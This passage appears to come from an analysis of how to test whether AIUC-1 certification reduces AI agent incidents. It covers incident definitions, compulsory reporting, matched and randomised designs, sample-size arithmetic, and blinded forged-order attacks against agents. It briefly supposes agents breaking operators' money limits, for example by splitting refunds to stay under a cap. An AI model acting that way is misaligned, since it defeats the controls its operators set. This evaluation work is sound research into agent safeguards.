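A useful study would first define an incident the same way for every agent. It might count any action that broke the operator's limits on moving money, changing records or disclosing data. The $900 refund would then count whether an attacker caused it or the model misread the rule, and so would nine $100 refunds that avoid the cap. The study should also record the size of each loss, so that a vendor with twenty $5 mistakes doesn't look worse than one that lost a million dollars.

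Reporting would have to be compulsory for both certified and uncertified vendors. AIUC could require it in its contracts, as HITRUST does for breaches, but that wouldn't bind uncertified vendors. Large buyers or insurers could require it from every vendor they deal with. A legal duty with a clear threshold can also work, as the government's list of healthcare breaches shows.

Even with compulsory reporting, certified vendors might report more failures because they detect more of them. AIUC-1 requires companies to log every tool call, which should help certified vendors notice their agents' mistakes, while an uncertified vendor with no logs could honestly report none. To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers would need to give both the same monitoring software or go through payment records themselves.

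Matching would pair certified and uncertified agents that do the same job, with similar tools, models, customers and spending limits. It would also need to account for the vendors' other certificates. ElevenLabs and Intercom, for example, both list ISO/IEC 42001 alongside AIUC-1, and the management system required by ISO/IEC 42001 might partly explain a good record.

Matching can't account for everything that makes a vendor careful, so a random waiting list would be better. If 120 vendors applied for AIUC-1, AIUC could certify a random half now and the rest a year later, and researchers could compare the two groups' failure rates during that year. All 120 wanted the certificate, so enthusiasm for it couldn't explain a difference. Vendors on the waiting list might start fixing their agents early, which would make certification look less effective than it is. Some would also refuse to wait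 if a big customer wanted the certificate immediately.

Few companies seem to score close to HITRUST's pass marks, which makes it hard to use the simpler method of comparing those that barely passed with those that barely failed. Such companies should be much alike apart from the certificate. The average i1 score in 2025 was over 98 against a pass mark of 83, and the average r2 score was about 74 against a pass mark of 62. Most companies can score at most 75 on the r2.

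**Size** is the main obstacle. Suppose uncertified agents have one incident per 10,000 agent-hours (an agent-hour is one agent running for one hour), and certification halves that. If the uncertified group has *a* incidents and the certified group *b*, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is roughly:

√(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the incident rate at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs the standard error of the log rate ratio to be about 0.25 (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 2.8). That requires about 49 incidents in the uncertified group and 25 in the certified one. At the assumed rate of one incident per 10,000 agent-hours without certification, each group would need 490,000 agent-hours, or 56 agents running day and night for a year. If certification prevented only a quarter of incidents, the study would need more than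 four times as many agent-hours.

The study needs dozens of separate vendors in each group, and AIUC-1 has only about 13 known holders. Operating hours are easier to collect. If all three million agents on ElevenLabs' platform ran at once, they would reach 490,000 hours in about ten minutes. But they share a platform and many of the same safeguards, so the study would mostly compare ElevenLabs with other companies. Incidents also cluster, because an attacker who finds a trick repeats it, so the study needs even more vendors.

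A smaller study could begin sooner. An independent laboratory could send the same forged orders to certified and uncertified agents, without telling the testers which was which, and count the payments. Test attacks succeed far more often than real incidents occur, so a dozen agents in each group might be enough to reveal a large difference. The test would not measure mistakes with honest customers. The uncertified vendors would also have to give permission, and those with the weakest agents would probably refuse, making the uncertified group look safer than it is.
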